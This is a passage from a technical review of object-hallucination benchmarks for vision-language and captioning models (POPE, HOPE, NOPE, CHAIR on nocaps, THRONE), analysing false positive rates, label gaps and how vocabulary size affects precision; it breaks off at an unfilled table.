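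Xie and colleagues don't report the false positive rate, but it follows from their figures. Each image has as many absent objects as present ones, so the rate is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. They also ran the same six models on POPE's adversarial set for COCO, which allows a comparison:

| Model | POPE adversarial, COCO | HOPE, co-occurrence | HOPE, name similarity | HOPE, image match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
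| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 9.5% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 9.3% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 6.1% | 12.3% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.2% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 10.3% | 14.0% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 12.6% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 24.1% |

Switching from COCO to Objects365 while keeping the same kind of negative roughly doubles the rate for four of the models and raises it by a quarter to a third for the two InternVL models. Choosing negatives by image match instead of co-occurrence raises the rate by another 50% to 86%.

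It is hard to say how much of the first increase comes from the longer list, because the models' recall is also 8 to 14 points lower on Objects365 than on COCO, and the choice of negatives cannot affect recall. The photographs may be harder, the objects smaller or the labels worse, and any of these could also raise the false positive rate.

Another experiment by Xie and colleagues gets closer to an answer because it keeps the photographs the same. They let the scoring method choose negatives from a quarter of the absent categories, then from half, three quarters and all of them. A quarter is about 90 categories, not many more than COCO has. Precision fell as the pool grew. This is partly built into the design, since six negatives chosen from a large pool score at least as high as six from part of it. But a high score only means that the object is plausible according to CLIP or the co-occurrence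 statistics. The fall in precision shows that the vision-language models wrongly report many of the same objects as present. A larger pool also contains more objects that the annotators missed, so some of the additional "hallucinations" may be correct answers. Xie and colleagues describe a manual check for another part of HOPE, but none for these negatives.

That other part produced the result in HOPE's abstract, a drop in precision of 9 to 23 points compared with POPE. Its questions pair an object that is in the image with a false description, such as a red car when the car is blue. Because the object is always there, they don't test for object hallucination. The comparison with POPE uses COCO images, so the drop has nothing to do with the number of categories. HOPE's tests on Visual Genome and Open Images also use this kind of question, and after filtering they cover only 265 and 97 categories.

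The form of the question can matter as much as the choice of negatives. Xie and colleagues also gave the models a list of candidate objects and asked which of them were in the image. On the co-occurrence set, LLaVA-OneVision went from the lowest precision of the six models to the highest (87.7%), and Qwen2.5-VL went from the highest to the lowest (71.9%). If each list contained the same six present and six absent objects as before, Qwen2.5-VL's false positive rate tripled to 31%, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell by more than half, to 8%. LLaVA-OneVision picked fewer objects, and its recall dropped from 80% to 58%. A low false positive rate on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well when it has to choose from a list.

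### POPE on A-OKVQA and GQA

Many papers report POPE scores on the COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA datasets. A-OKVQA's questions require general knowledge, and its photographs also come from COCO. GQA has 1,702 object classes, but its version of POPE does not test a much larger vocabulary, because Li and colleagues identified the objects in A-OKVQA and GQA with an automatic segmentation tool instead of using GQA's labels. The vocabulary is therefore limited to what the tool can recognise, and a negative is an object that the tool did not find.

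Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, tested three older models on all three versions. They report accuracy and how far the share of yes answers is from 50%. When half of the questions are about absent objects, the false positive rate equals the share of yes answers minus the accuracy, plus 50 percentage points. The rates below are for the models without any mitigation:

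| Model | Negatives | COCO | A-OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Popular | 17.0% | 35.1% | 46.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Adversarial | 30.7% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| InstructBLIP | Popular | 20.2% | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 25.7% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Popular | 38.1% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Adversarial | 45.2% | 67.9% | 55.0% |

The 46.5% share of yes answers for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA's popular set is a corrected figure. The printed share is inconsistent with the accuracy and F1 in the same row, so the corrected one is calculated from that accuracy and the model's recall on the other GQA sets.

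All three models hallucinate more on A-OKVQA and GQA than on COCO, and the adversarial rates nearly double for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Much of this increase doesn't show up in F1. LLaVA-1.5 answers yes more often on GQA than on COCO, whether or not the object is present, which raises its recall on the adversarial sets from 89% to 96%. Its F1 therefore falls only five points, from 81.0% to 75.9%.

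The table shows more apparent hallucination on the more varied dataset, but the automatic labels are a more likely cause than the photographs, since those in GQA also come from COCO's collection.

Missed labels could account for all of LLaVA-1.5's measured 57.1% yes rate on GQA's adversarial negatives only if about 40% of those negatives were wrong. This estimate comes from the formula for missed labels and assumes that the model says yes to 30.7% of absent objects, as it does on COCO, and to 96% of the present ones that the tool missed. RePOPE found that 2.2% of the adversarial negatives were wrong on COCO. An automatic tool could easily do several times worse than COCO's annotators, but 40% seems too high, so missed labels probably explain only part of the increase. The size of the rest will remain unknown until someone checks these questions by hand, as Neuhaus and Hein did for COCO.

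Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for some of the yes answers. When they asked the GQA questions without an image, the share of yes answers was already high. With images, the share rose from the random to the popular to the adversarial set. They conclude that the language model inside a vision-language model tends to answer yes, and that this tendency carries over when the image is ambiguous.

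Comparisons like these are only reliable within a single table. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, also tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's adversarial set for COCO and got an accuracy of 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.1% that Liu and colleagues report. But recall was 73% instead of 89%, and the false positive rate works out at 14.8% instead of 30.7%. Liu and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word, whereas Chen and colleagues drew words at random according to the model's probabilities, and there may have been other differences in set-up. Comparing the 2026 paper's false positive rate on COCO with the 2025 paper's rate on GQA would suggest that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates almost four times as often on GQA, but the difference within the 2025 table is less than twofold.

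### Questions that take the object for granted

People are more likely to ask a vision-language model what colour an umbrella is, or how many umbrellas there are, than whether there is one at all. If there is no umbrella, the model has to say so even though the question doesn't offer "no" as an answer. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 29,500 such questions about Open Images photographs, where the right answer is always a word like "none", "nobody", "nowhere" or "zero".

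They generated the questions with ChatGPT, in two steps:

1. ChatGPT gets a caption of the image and its object labels, and lists objects that are missing from both. Depending on the instruction, these are closely related to the scene, loosely related or unrelated.
2. The researchers put each object into a question template written by people, and ChatGPT rephrases the question so that the wording varies.

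This method does not use a fixed list of categories, so ChatGPT can name any object. But ChatGPT is not given the photograph, and both Open Images labels and captions miss many objects, so a fair number of the "absent" objects may be present. Three people checked 150 of the questions and judged about 92% of them valid. When ChatGPT wrote questions in a single step, only about half of those that passed the automatic checks were valid. Some were too vague, such as "What is not included in this image?", and others were about objects that the caption mentioned.

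An error rate of around 8% is acceptable for this benchmark because all ten models did very badly on it, scoring below 10%. The models were small by today's standards and dated from 2023 or earlier. Their training may also have taught them not to expect answers like "none" or "nobody", since Lovenia and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had such an answer. The result reflects how these models respond to a false assumption more than how they see.

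Lovenia and colleagues also found that models hallucinate more when the questions use more varied words, when the absent object fits the scene, and when the question allows a wide range of answers. The scene result agrees with POPE and HOPE. The word-variety result concerns the wording of whole questions, so it does not show that a larger object vocabulary causes more hallucination. They measured variety by how seldom words repeat, so "Could you tell me where the umbrella is?" adds to it as much as a rare noun does. Questions about more kinds of object also contain more different words, and NOPE does not separate the effect of the objects from the effect of the phrasing. A test could separate them by keeping the question template fixed and changing only the noun, as POPE does.

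*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark that includes both kinds of question. Its first questions cover present objects, absent objects unrelated to the scene, and absent objects that would fit the scene. Follow-up questions assume that an absent object that would fit is present, and request an attribute such as its colour. If a model correctly answers that there is no umbrella but then describes the umbrella as red, the assumption in the question caused the error.

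Other recent benchmarks also study what makes a question hard. *DO-Bench* (2026) reports that errors about whether an object exists depend systematically on how well the model can see the relevant part of the image and how strongly the context suggests the object. *FINER* (2026) finds that models hallucinate when a question mentions things that are in the image but also contains a small mismatch.

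*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models with multiple-choice questions about several photographs at once. On questions about object presence, average accuracy was 62.4% for easy cases and 51.9% when the absent object was one that the scene suggested. Min and colleagues chose these objects by co-occurrence and with CLIP, much as in HOPE. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, scored 64.4% and 63.1% on the whole benchmark, which also covers counting, attributes and positions. The presence questions use a corrected version of COCO's labels, so the results show that plausible negatives are still harder for recent models, but they don't show what happens with a longer list of categories.

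There seems to be no established existence probe built on the verified negatives in LVIS.

### Asking about every category

*THRONE*, which is mainly a benchmark for free captioning, includes an extended version of POPE called POPE-Complete. It avoids the problem of choosing negatives by asking about all eighty COCO categories in each of the 5,000 validation images, which comes to 400,000 questions per model. *THRONE* gives full results for two versions of LLaVA. The last column is an estimate that assumes an average of three COCO categories per image for POPE-Complete:

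| Model | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | POPE | 81.9% | 90.8% | 86.1% | 20% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | POPE-Complete | 58.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | about 2% |
| LLaVA-v1.3 | POPE | 58.0% | 98.4% | 73.0% | 71% |
| LLaVA-v1.3 | POPE-Complete | 7.7% | 99.2% | 14.3% | about 46% |

*THRONE* concludes that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, which is right for precision, but false positive rates are higher on POPE. LLaVA-v1.5 says yes to about one in five of POPE's negatives and only about one in fifty of all absent categories, because POPE has many plausible negatives and uses images with more objects. Its precision is still lower when the questions cover all categories, because an average image has 77 absent categories and only three present ones, so even a 2% false positive rate produces nearly two wrong yes answers per image. LLaVA-v1.3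 gives about 36, so it is close to saying yes to half the list regardless of the image.

How precision depends on the length of the list is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let V be the number of categories in the vocabulary, n the number present in the image, r the recall and f the false positive rate. If the tester asks about every category, then:

precision = (r × n) ÷ (r × n + f × (V − n))

Suppose that six objects are present and that the model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It correctly says yes to 5.4 objects per image, however long the list is. The wrong answers are another matter:

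| Questions per image | Absent objects asked about | Wrong yes answers | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test: 6 present, 6 absent | 6 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All 80 COCO categories | 74 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| All 365 Objects365 categories | 359 | 7.2 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| All 1,203 categories in the current LVIS | 1,197 | 23.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

A balanced test gives 0.98 for all three vocabularies, but with the longest one, more than four in five of the objects the model reports are not in the image. The last row is hypothetical because LVIS uses federated annotation.

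Assuming that the false positive rate stays at 2% is too pessimistic, because most of the categories that a longer list adds will be easy to rule out. In the living-room example, the rate fell from 4.9% to 3.1%. But to keep the precision of 0.78 it has with 80 categories, the model would need a rate of 0.4% with 365 categories and 0.12% with 1,203. That would only happen if the longer lists added almost no categories that the model might mistake for part of the scene. HOPE's experiment with different pool sizes suggests that they do add such categories.

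*THRONE* also shows this effect on free captions. It scores the same kind of caption once for all eighty categories and once with POPE's selection of images and categories. For LLaVA-v1.5, precision is 81.5% with POPE's selection and 68.1% with all categories, and across eleven models the difference ranges from 5 to 34 points. The captions were already written, so the difference comes from POPE's selection, which leaves out most of the categories that a caption could get wrong.

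The same arithmetic probably explains the lowest scores in HOPE. When Xie and colleagues combined the negatives from their three scoring methods into what they call the hardest setting, precision fell to between 55% and 68%. They attribute the drop to the three kinds of negative complementing each other. But they do not say how many negatives the combined set has, and their figures suggest that it has about three times as many as each separate set. Qwen2.5-VL gives 0.64, 0.73 and 0.97 wrong yes answers per image in the separate tests, a total of 2.3, and 2.0 in the combined test. For all six models, the combined number is between 85% and 90% of the sum, as one would expect if the combined set contains nearly all the negatives from the other three.

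If the hardest setting has 18 questions about absent objects per image, Qwen2.5-VL's false positive rate there would be 11%, about the same as with co-occurrence alone. If it has six, the rate would be 33%, twice that of the most misleading of the three sets, which is implausible for a mixture of them. So the combined questions are probably no harder than the separate ones, and the setting just has more questions about absent objects.

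Which measure is more useful depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks an assistant whether there is a knife on the table wants a low false positive rate for objects that could plausibly be there, and HOPE's image-match questions come close to testing this. A company tagging its photo archive from a list of a thousand keywords needs to know how many of the tags will be wrong. A balanced test helps with that only if its results are corrected for the length of the list.

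The correction can be made without asking every question. Random negatives are a fair sample of all absent categories, so multiplying the false positive rate on them by the number of absent categories gives the expected number of wrong yes answers per image. InternVL2.5-26B has a false positive rate of 4.0% on POPE's random set, so it would give about three wrong yes answers for an image in which 74 COCO categories are absent. This estimate gets less precise as the vocabulary grows, because the false positive rate on random negatives becomes very small. At a rate of 0.4%, a set of 1,500 questions would produce about six false positives, far too few to tell two good models apart.

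## Do captioning models hallucinate more on objects outside COCO?

Captioning models from 2022 hallucinated more when they described photographs of objects outside COCO, in some cases about three times as often. Three vision-language models from 2023 hallucinated about as often on such photographs as on COCO. Both results come from tests on nocaps ("novel object captioning at scale"), a benchmark introduced by Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018). It tests whether a model can learn what an object looks like from labelled images and then describe it, as a person can, even if its training captions never mention that object. COCO's captions teach a model to describe dogs and umbrellas, for example, but not accordions or dolphins. The rules therefore allow training on COCO's captions and the labelled boxes of Open Images, but not on any other captions written by people. Models trained on web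 captions compete on a separate leaderboard, because those captions may already mention the objects missing from COCO's.

### Which photographs count as out-of-domain

nocaps has 15,100 photographs from the validation and test sets of Open Images. Agrawal and colleagues excluded every image with only one object class, kept every image with more than six, and sampled the rest so that common classes such as person and car would not dominate. As a result, the photographs have an average of 4.0 classes each, compared with 2.9 in COCO, and almost 22% have more than six classes, compared with less than 10% in COCO.

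Crowd workers wrote eleven captions for each nocaps image. Ten serve as references and the eleventh as a human baseline. In a pilot study, a worker described a red panda as "a brown rodent", so Agrawal and colleagues showed workers a list of the labelled objects in each image.

The labels also determine which of three groups an image belongs to:

- **In-domain** images contain only objects from 119 classes. These are the eighty COCO categories and 39 others that COCO's captions mention more than a thousand times, such as table, plate and tree. The test set has 1,311 of these images.
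- **Near-domain** images contain both in-domain objects and objects from 394 other classes. With 7,406 test images, this is by far the largest group.
- **Out-of-domain** images contain only objects from the 394 other classes. There are 1,883 in the test set.

An out-of-domain image should thus contain no people, cars, chairs or trees, but it may contain some that nobody labelled, because the labels in Open Images have many gaps. One out-of-domain example in the nocaps paper shows a tank at a petrol station, and one of its ten reference captions mentions a truck, which is a COCO category.

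Captioning models can hallucinate COCO objects in out-of-domain images. When Agrawal and colleagues tested a captioner trained only on COCO, it described a man with a rifle as holding a baseball bat, and a dolphin's fin as a bird. In both cases, the model mistook an unfamiliar object for a familiar one, since baseball bats and birds are COCO categories. A single hallucination rate for out-of-domain images combines this error with a different one, inventing an object that has no counterpart in the image, such as a dolphin in an empty sea.

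### From 600 classes to 139 or 90

Open Images has 600 classes with bounding boxes, and many of these classes overlap, so researchers use the dataset's class hierarchy to merge them before running CHAIR on nocaps.

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* keeps every class that has subclasses and every class that has neither a parent nor subclasses. It counts all others as the broader class above them, which leaves 139 categories. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) keeps only the broader classes, which leaves 90, and *ClipTTT* (Nath, Das and colleagues, 2026) does the same. The other 49 categories are presumably the classes that stand alone, so the shorter list would not count it as a hallucination when a caption invents one of them.

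The test has 90 categories, only slightly more than COCO's 80, and they are coarser. If cellos and violins both count as musical instruments, a model can call every cello a violin without penalty. If dogs and horses both count as animals, it may even be able to add a dog to the caption of a horse photograph without penalty. COCO has separate categories for dogs and horses, so the same mistake would count as a hallucination there. Merging categories should therefore make nocaps scores look better than COCO scores for errors within a group, and it hides many fine distinctions that a dataset with 600 classes could have tested.

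The datasets also differ in their reference captions, which CHAIR uses to fill gaps in the labels. nocaps has ten per image and COCO has about five, so an unlabelled object has more chances to be mentioned in nocaps. But the nocaps caption writers saw the labels, and may have written about the listed objects rather than those the labels missed.

### Captioning models from 2022

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* tested VinVL, BLIP and OFA, three of the best captioning models at the time. All were pretrained on millions of images with text, then fine-tuned on COCO's captions. Some versions were trained further with a reward for generating captions that scored high on CIDEr, the standard measure of similarity to human captions. The table gives CHAIR scores in percent for COCO's test set and the out-of-domain validation images of nocaps.

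| Model | CIDEr training | COCO, CHAIR_s | COCO, CHAIR_i | Out-of-domain, CHAIR_s | Out-of-domain, CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | No | 10.0 | 5.3 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| VinVL Base | Yes | 10.9 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| BLIP Base | No | 8.9 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| BLIP Large | No | 8.8 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| OFA Large | No | 8.9 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| OFA Large | Yes | 8.1 | 4.2 | 12.4 | 7.1 |

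The six models' CHAIR_s scores are within three points of each other on COCO but range from 10.2% to 32.1% on out-of-domain images. COCO scores are a poor guide to how badly VinVL does on unfamiliar objects and how much CIDEr training harms it. That training raised VinVL's CHAIR_s by 0.9 points on COCO and 10.9 points out-of-domain. It also raised VinVL's out-of-domain CIDEr score from 83.1 to 87.5, so the model would seem to have improved if judged by CIDEr alone.

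The paper suggests that the reward encourages models to add details that often occur in human captions, whether or not they are in the image. Before the extra training, VinVL correctly described a bin with a face painted on it. Afterwards, it reported a picture of a dog on the bin. OFA's caption for a chest of drawers added a mirror that wasn't there.

CIDEr training lowers OFA's CHAIR_s on COCO but raises it out-of-domain. The version with this training has the lowest CHAIR_s of all six models on COCO, but out-of-domain it is also worse than both BLIP models. This reversal is less certain than the result for VinVL. The 0.8-point difference on COCO is about forty captions out of 5,000. The out-of-domain validation set has perhaps a thousand images, so the 2.2-point difference there is only about twenty captions, and some of it could be chance.

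The same paper compared eight image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers for the language part to work with. Each encoder was connected to the same text decoder, which learned to write captions from COCO alone. CHAIR_s was between 2.6 and 3.2 times as high out-of-domain as on COCO for all eight. These three show how the order can change:

| Image encoder | How it reads the image | COCO, CHAIR_s | Out-of-domain, CHAIR_s |
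|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-152 | Objects found by a detector | 12.9 | 41.1 |
| RN50×64 | Whole image, as a grid | 13.2 | 36.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Whole image, in patches | 11.6 | 33.5 |

ResNeXt-152 and RN50×64 are practically tied on COCO, but RN50×64 is clearly better out-of-domain. ResNeXt-152 is part of an object detector trained on COCO and Visual Genome, which passes on only the regions where it detects something. If it misses or misidentifies an unfamiliar object, the decoder has little other information about that object. RN50×64 comes from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with text. RN50×64 is also nearly seven times as large, so it is unclear whether the detector, the training data or the size made the difference.

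### Vision-language models from 2023

The models in those tests wrote one short sentence per image. Deng and colleagues asked InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5 to describe each image in detail, with up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words). They drew 500 images from each set and averaged the results over three runs. Each cell gives CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i in percent, then the average number of words per description.

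| Model | COCO | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 57.9 / 17.1 / 103 | 55.7 / 15.4 / 103 | 51.3 / 17.3 / 98 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 52.7 / 16.0 / 89 | 39.5 / 10.1 / 78 | 36.4 / 12.4 / 68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.7 / 13.1 / 80 | 46.1 / 12.2 / 80 | 40.2 / 14.2 / 69 |

None of the three models shows the doubling or tripling of hallucination rates found in 2022. All three have a lower CHAIR_s on out-of-domain images than on COCO. CHAIR_i is nearly the same for InstructBLIP, about one point higher for LLaVA-1.5, and almost four points lower for mPLUG-Owl2.

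Part of the fall in CHAIR_s comes from shorter descriptions, which give a model fewer chances to hallucinate. Deng and colleagues found that later sentences in a description are more likely to contain a hallucination, even when the earlier ones have none. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions are 14% shorter out-of-domain and its CHAIR_s is 10% lower, so length alone could account for its improvement. For the other two models, CHAIR_s falls by more than length does.

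Deng and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to their own sentences. The average was higher on COCO images than on out-of-domain images, which they attribute to the use of COCO images in training. The lower probabilities on unfamiliar objects did not lead to more captions with hallucinations.

### The same test with blurred photographs

*ClipTTT* reports much worse figures for LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR_s was 63.3% and CHAIR_i was 24.0% on near-domain images, compared with 64.2% and 34.0% on out-of-domain images. Comparing these with the usual COCO scores would suggest that unfamiliar objects greatly increase hallucination.

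But the photographs were almost certainly damaged on purpose. The paper is about keeping models reliable on poor-quality images, and its set-up specifies the most severe level of corruption for all experiments. Its main results cover fifteen kinds of corruption, and the further analyses use only zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards as if the camera had zoomed during the exposure. The nocaps results are not among the main ones, though the paper does not label them as blurred. On clean COCO images, Nath and colleagues report a CHAIR_s of 49.2% and a CHAIR_i of 13.1%, close to the 44.7% and 13.1% of Deng and colleagues. So it would be strange for the two papers' CHAIR_s to differ by 17 points near-domain and 24 points out-of-domain if both had used clean nocaps images.

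A fair comparison therefore uses Nath and colleagues' COCO results with the same blur. The table gives CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i for LLaVA-1.5, with the clean figures from Deng and colleagues:

| Images | Clean | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.7 / 13.1 | 56.4 / 21.2 |
| Near-domain | 46.1 / 12.2 | 63.3 / 24.0 |
| Out-of-domain | 40.2 / 14.2 | 64.2 / 34.0 |

Blur adds about eight points to CHAIR_i on COCO and about twenty points out-of-domain. Zoom blur produced the highest CHAIR_i of the fifteen corruptions on COCO, at 21.2%, compared with an average of 15.4%.

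One explanation is that when a model can recognize little in an image, it guesses objects that are common in photographs, such as people, cars and chairs. These guesses are often right on COCO, but out-of-domain images by definition have no labels for any of these objects, so the guesses nearly always count as hallucinations. The model may be guessing no more often than it does on COCO. Clean images would also be affected, but less, because the model would guess less often on them.

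### How CHAIR_s can stay flat while CHAIR_i rises

In *ClipTTT*, CHAIR_s is less than one point higher on out-of-domain images than on near-domain images, while CHAIR_i is ten points higher. The increases can differ this much because CHAIR_s counts captions with at least one hallucination, regardless of how many each caption has.

Suppose that the average near-domain description names 5 objects, of which 1.2 are absent. CHAIR_i is then 24%. It can rise to 34% in two ways without any change in the share of captions that contain a hallucination:

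- The description still names 5 objects, but 1.7 are now absent, because the captions that already had a hallucination have more of them.
- The description still has 1.2 absent objects but names only 3.5 in total, because the model mentions fewer objects that are really there.

In the second case, the model invents no more than before. Its descriptions have just become less informative.

The paper's F1 scores suggest that this is at least part of what happened. LLaVA-1.5's F1 is 59.7% on COCO and 46.3% out-of-domain. If these scores come from the same blurred images and precision equals 100% minus CHAIR_i, recall (the share of present objects that a description names) is about 48% on COCO and 36% out-of-domain. The same pattern is weaker in the clean results. From near-domain to out-of-domain images, CHAIR_i rises by about two points for all three models while CHAIR_s falls, and the descriptions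 get shorter.

Both papers also tested remedies on nocaps. Deng and colleagues had the model generate several candidates for each next sentence and kept the ones that CLIP scored as closest to the image. For LLaVA-1.5, this reduced CHAIR_s from 44.7% to 29.7% on COCO and from 40.2% to 28.8% out-of-domain. Nath and colleagues briefly trained the model on each image separately, using whichever of its own captions CLIP scored highest. Out-of-domain, CHAIR_s fell from 64.2% to 49.5%, but CHAIR_i fell only from 34.0% to 30.2%.

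There seem to be no CHAIR results on clean nocaps images for newer models. Nath and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2-2B only on corrupted COCO images. Other recent work still uses COCO for CHAIR, including *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), which uses 500 COCO images.

### Do unfamiliar objects cause the difference?

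VinVL's CHAIR_s is twice as high out-of-domain as on COCO, but any comparison between COCO and Open Images changes the photographs and labels as well as the objects. This one also changes the list of categories and the reference captions.

People do not find the out-of-domain photographs hard to describe, although busier photographs give a model more to confuse. On the validation set, human captions had a CIDEr score of 84.4 in-domain and 95.7 out-of-domain, while the score of the captioner trained only on COCO fell from 78.1 to 31.3. The human writers were given object labels, and CIDEr does not measure hallucination, but the model's drop is too large to attribute to the pictures being harder in general.

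Missing labels can raise the scores on both datasets. In a COCO example from *Seeing It or Not?* (2025), LLaVA correctly mentioned a handbag, but CHAIR marked it as hallucinated because the handbag was so inconspicuous that the annotators had left it out. Open Images has more missing labels than COCO, so the same model could appear to hallucinate more on nocaps even if it made no more mistakes.

Other models' scores put a rough limit on this effect. BLIP's captions have a CHAIR_s of 10.5% on the same out-of-domain images, with the same labels and 139 categories. If its captions are about as detailed as VinVL's, labelling mistakes are unlikely to account for more than 10.5 points of VinVL's 21.2% or 32.1%. BLIP and OFA without CIDEr training score only 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than on COCO. Differences in labels and categories could easily produce a rise of that size, even if unfamiliar objects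 had no effect.

Word matching also introduces errors. Chen and colleagues left "orange", which is often a colour, out of their main COCO results. Other vocabularies have different ambiguous words. If a list includes bats as animals, for example, a scorer could mistake a baseball bat for one. COCO's scorer also uses a list of synonyms made for its eighty categories, and the Open Images hierarchy does not provide one. A caption can therefore name an object with a word that isn't in the scorer's vocabulary, and the mention will count as neither correct nor hallucinated.

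The strongest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* that changed only the training. With the ViT-L/14 encoder and COCO captions alone, CHAIR_s was 11.6% on COCO and 33.5% out-of-domain. The researchers then trained the model on other captions before the COCO stage:

| Captions used before COCO | COCO, CHAIR_s | Out-of-domain, CHAIR_s | Out-of-domain, CIDEr |
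|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 33.5 | 59.8 |
| Visual Genome | 9.8 | 13.9 | 62.8 |
| CC3M (three million images with text from the web) | 10.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 |

Training with Visual Genome's captions shrank the gap between the two datasets from 22 points to 4. The test photographs, categories and scoring stayed the same, so they cannot by themselves have caused the original gap. Most of it arose because the model had learned to write captions only from COCO, whose captions had not covered the unfamiliar objects.

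After training on Visual Genome, the model hallucinated less on nocaps partly because it named fewer objects, 0.24 fewer per caption. If captions had named about two objects before, the CHAIR_i scores (24.2% before and 9.0% after) imply that hallucinated objects fell from about 0.48 to 0.16 per caption, so most of the hallucinated objects that disappeared were not replaced by correct ones. For a photograph of a printer, the earlier model wrote about a pair of scissors on a piece of paper, while the later one wrote "A large black machine", which is true but vague. Training on CC3M reduced hallucination by nearly as much and also raised the CIDEr score by more than half, which suggests that the model had learned to name more of what was in the images.

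The 2022 models had all been fine-tuned on COCO captions, and many later vision-language models have seen COCO images during training. A gap between COCO and nocaps scores may therefore partly reflect unusually good performance on COCO.

nocaps has images that would allow a better comparison. The in-domain photographs come from the same source as the out-of-domain ones, with the same kind of labels and captions, but show familiar objects. None of the three papers reports CHAIR for them in its main results. A tester could run current models on clean images from both groups, using one list of categories, and count hallucinated COCO objects separately from hallucinated novel ones. The separate counts would show whether a model invents dolphins or merely mistakes them for birds.

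## Does the ranking of models change between COCO and Objects365?

*THRONE* scored detailed descriptions by eleven vision-language models on COCO and Objects365 and reported that the rankings agree closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.900 when one model is left out. With all eleven, the correlation on the benchmark's main score is about 0.70. For six models that Chen and colleagues ran on the same two datasets in 2026, the correlation is about −0.6. Neither of the lower figures is conclusive, because Objects365's labels are probably less complete than COCO's, and missing labels penalize some models more than others.

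### How THRONE scores a description

CHAIR looks for words from a list. THRONE instead uses a language-model judge, which reads the description and decides which objects it asserts. The procedure is as follows:

1. The tester gives the vision-language model a photograph and the instruction "Describe this image in detail."
2. Three judges read the description without seeing the photograph. They are FLAN-T5 models, open language models with 250 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters.
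3. Each judge answers yes or no for every category in the vocabulary, in three wordings. For a bench, these ask whether there is one in the image, whether the text implies that there is one, and whether the text explicitly mentions one.
4. This gives nine answers per category. Nine yeses mean that the description asserts the object, and nine noes mean that it doesn't. If the answers are mixed, the category is dropped for that image.
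5. An asserted object without a label counts as hallucinated.

This takes 3.6 million answers per vision-language model for COCO's 5,000 validation images and eighty categories. Unlike CHAIR, the judges can recognise when something is mentioned only hypothetically, such as shoppers who might like a fruit shop's display.

Precision is the share of asserted objects that have a label, so 100% minus precision is a hallucination rate much like CHAIR_i. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the description asserts. THRONE calculates both in two ways. The overall figures pool all mentions, so common categories such as people dominate them. The class-wise figures average the precision and recall of each category, so toothbrushes count as much as people.

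The main score combines class-wise precision and recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the F1 that POPE uses. THRONE sets β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

InstructBLIP, for example, has a class-wise precision of 77.2% and a recall of 71.9% on COCO, so its F0.5 is 76.1%. F0.5 includes recall because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. LRV-Instruction-v2's descriptions have a median length of 103 characters, about a fifth of the length of most other models' descriptions. It ranks second in overall precision on COCO but sixth in F0.5.

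THRONE tested its judges against a manual check of 165 descriptions of COCO images, two thirds of them cases where THRONE and CHAIR disagreed. Weighted by how often the two methods disagree, the results imply that 96% of THRONE's judgements and 91% of CHAIR's are right. Most of THRONE's remaining errors come from COCO's definitions. For instance, COCO's "tv" category includes computer monitors, but a judge marks the TV as absent when a description mentions a monitor.

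The unanimous vote also affects the scores. For ten of the models, *THRONE* reports the share of image-category pairs that the vote drops, which is between 2.4% and 3.6% for all but one. Even 2.4% of eighty categories is about two per image, and an average COCO image has only about three labelled categories. With a simple majority vote instead, MiniGPT-4's overall precision falls from 81.7% to 74.8%. The order of the models hardly changes, with rank correlations above 0.94 between voting rules.

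### Eleven models on both datasets

For the larger vocabulary, the team took 5,110 images from the validation set of Objects365 and asked the judges about all 365 categories. They chose this dataset because it aims for exhaustive annotation, and because none of the eleven models had trained on it, whereas many had trained on COCO. The table gives overall precision and recall, then class-wise F0.5 with the model's rank in brackets, all in percent:

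| Model | COCO, precision / recall | Objects365, precision / recall | COCO, F0.5 | Objects365, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
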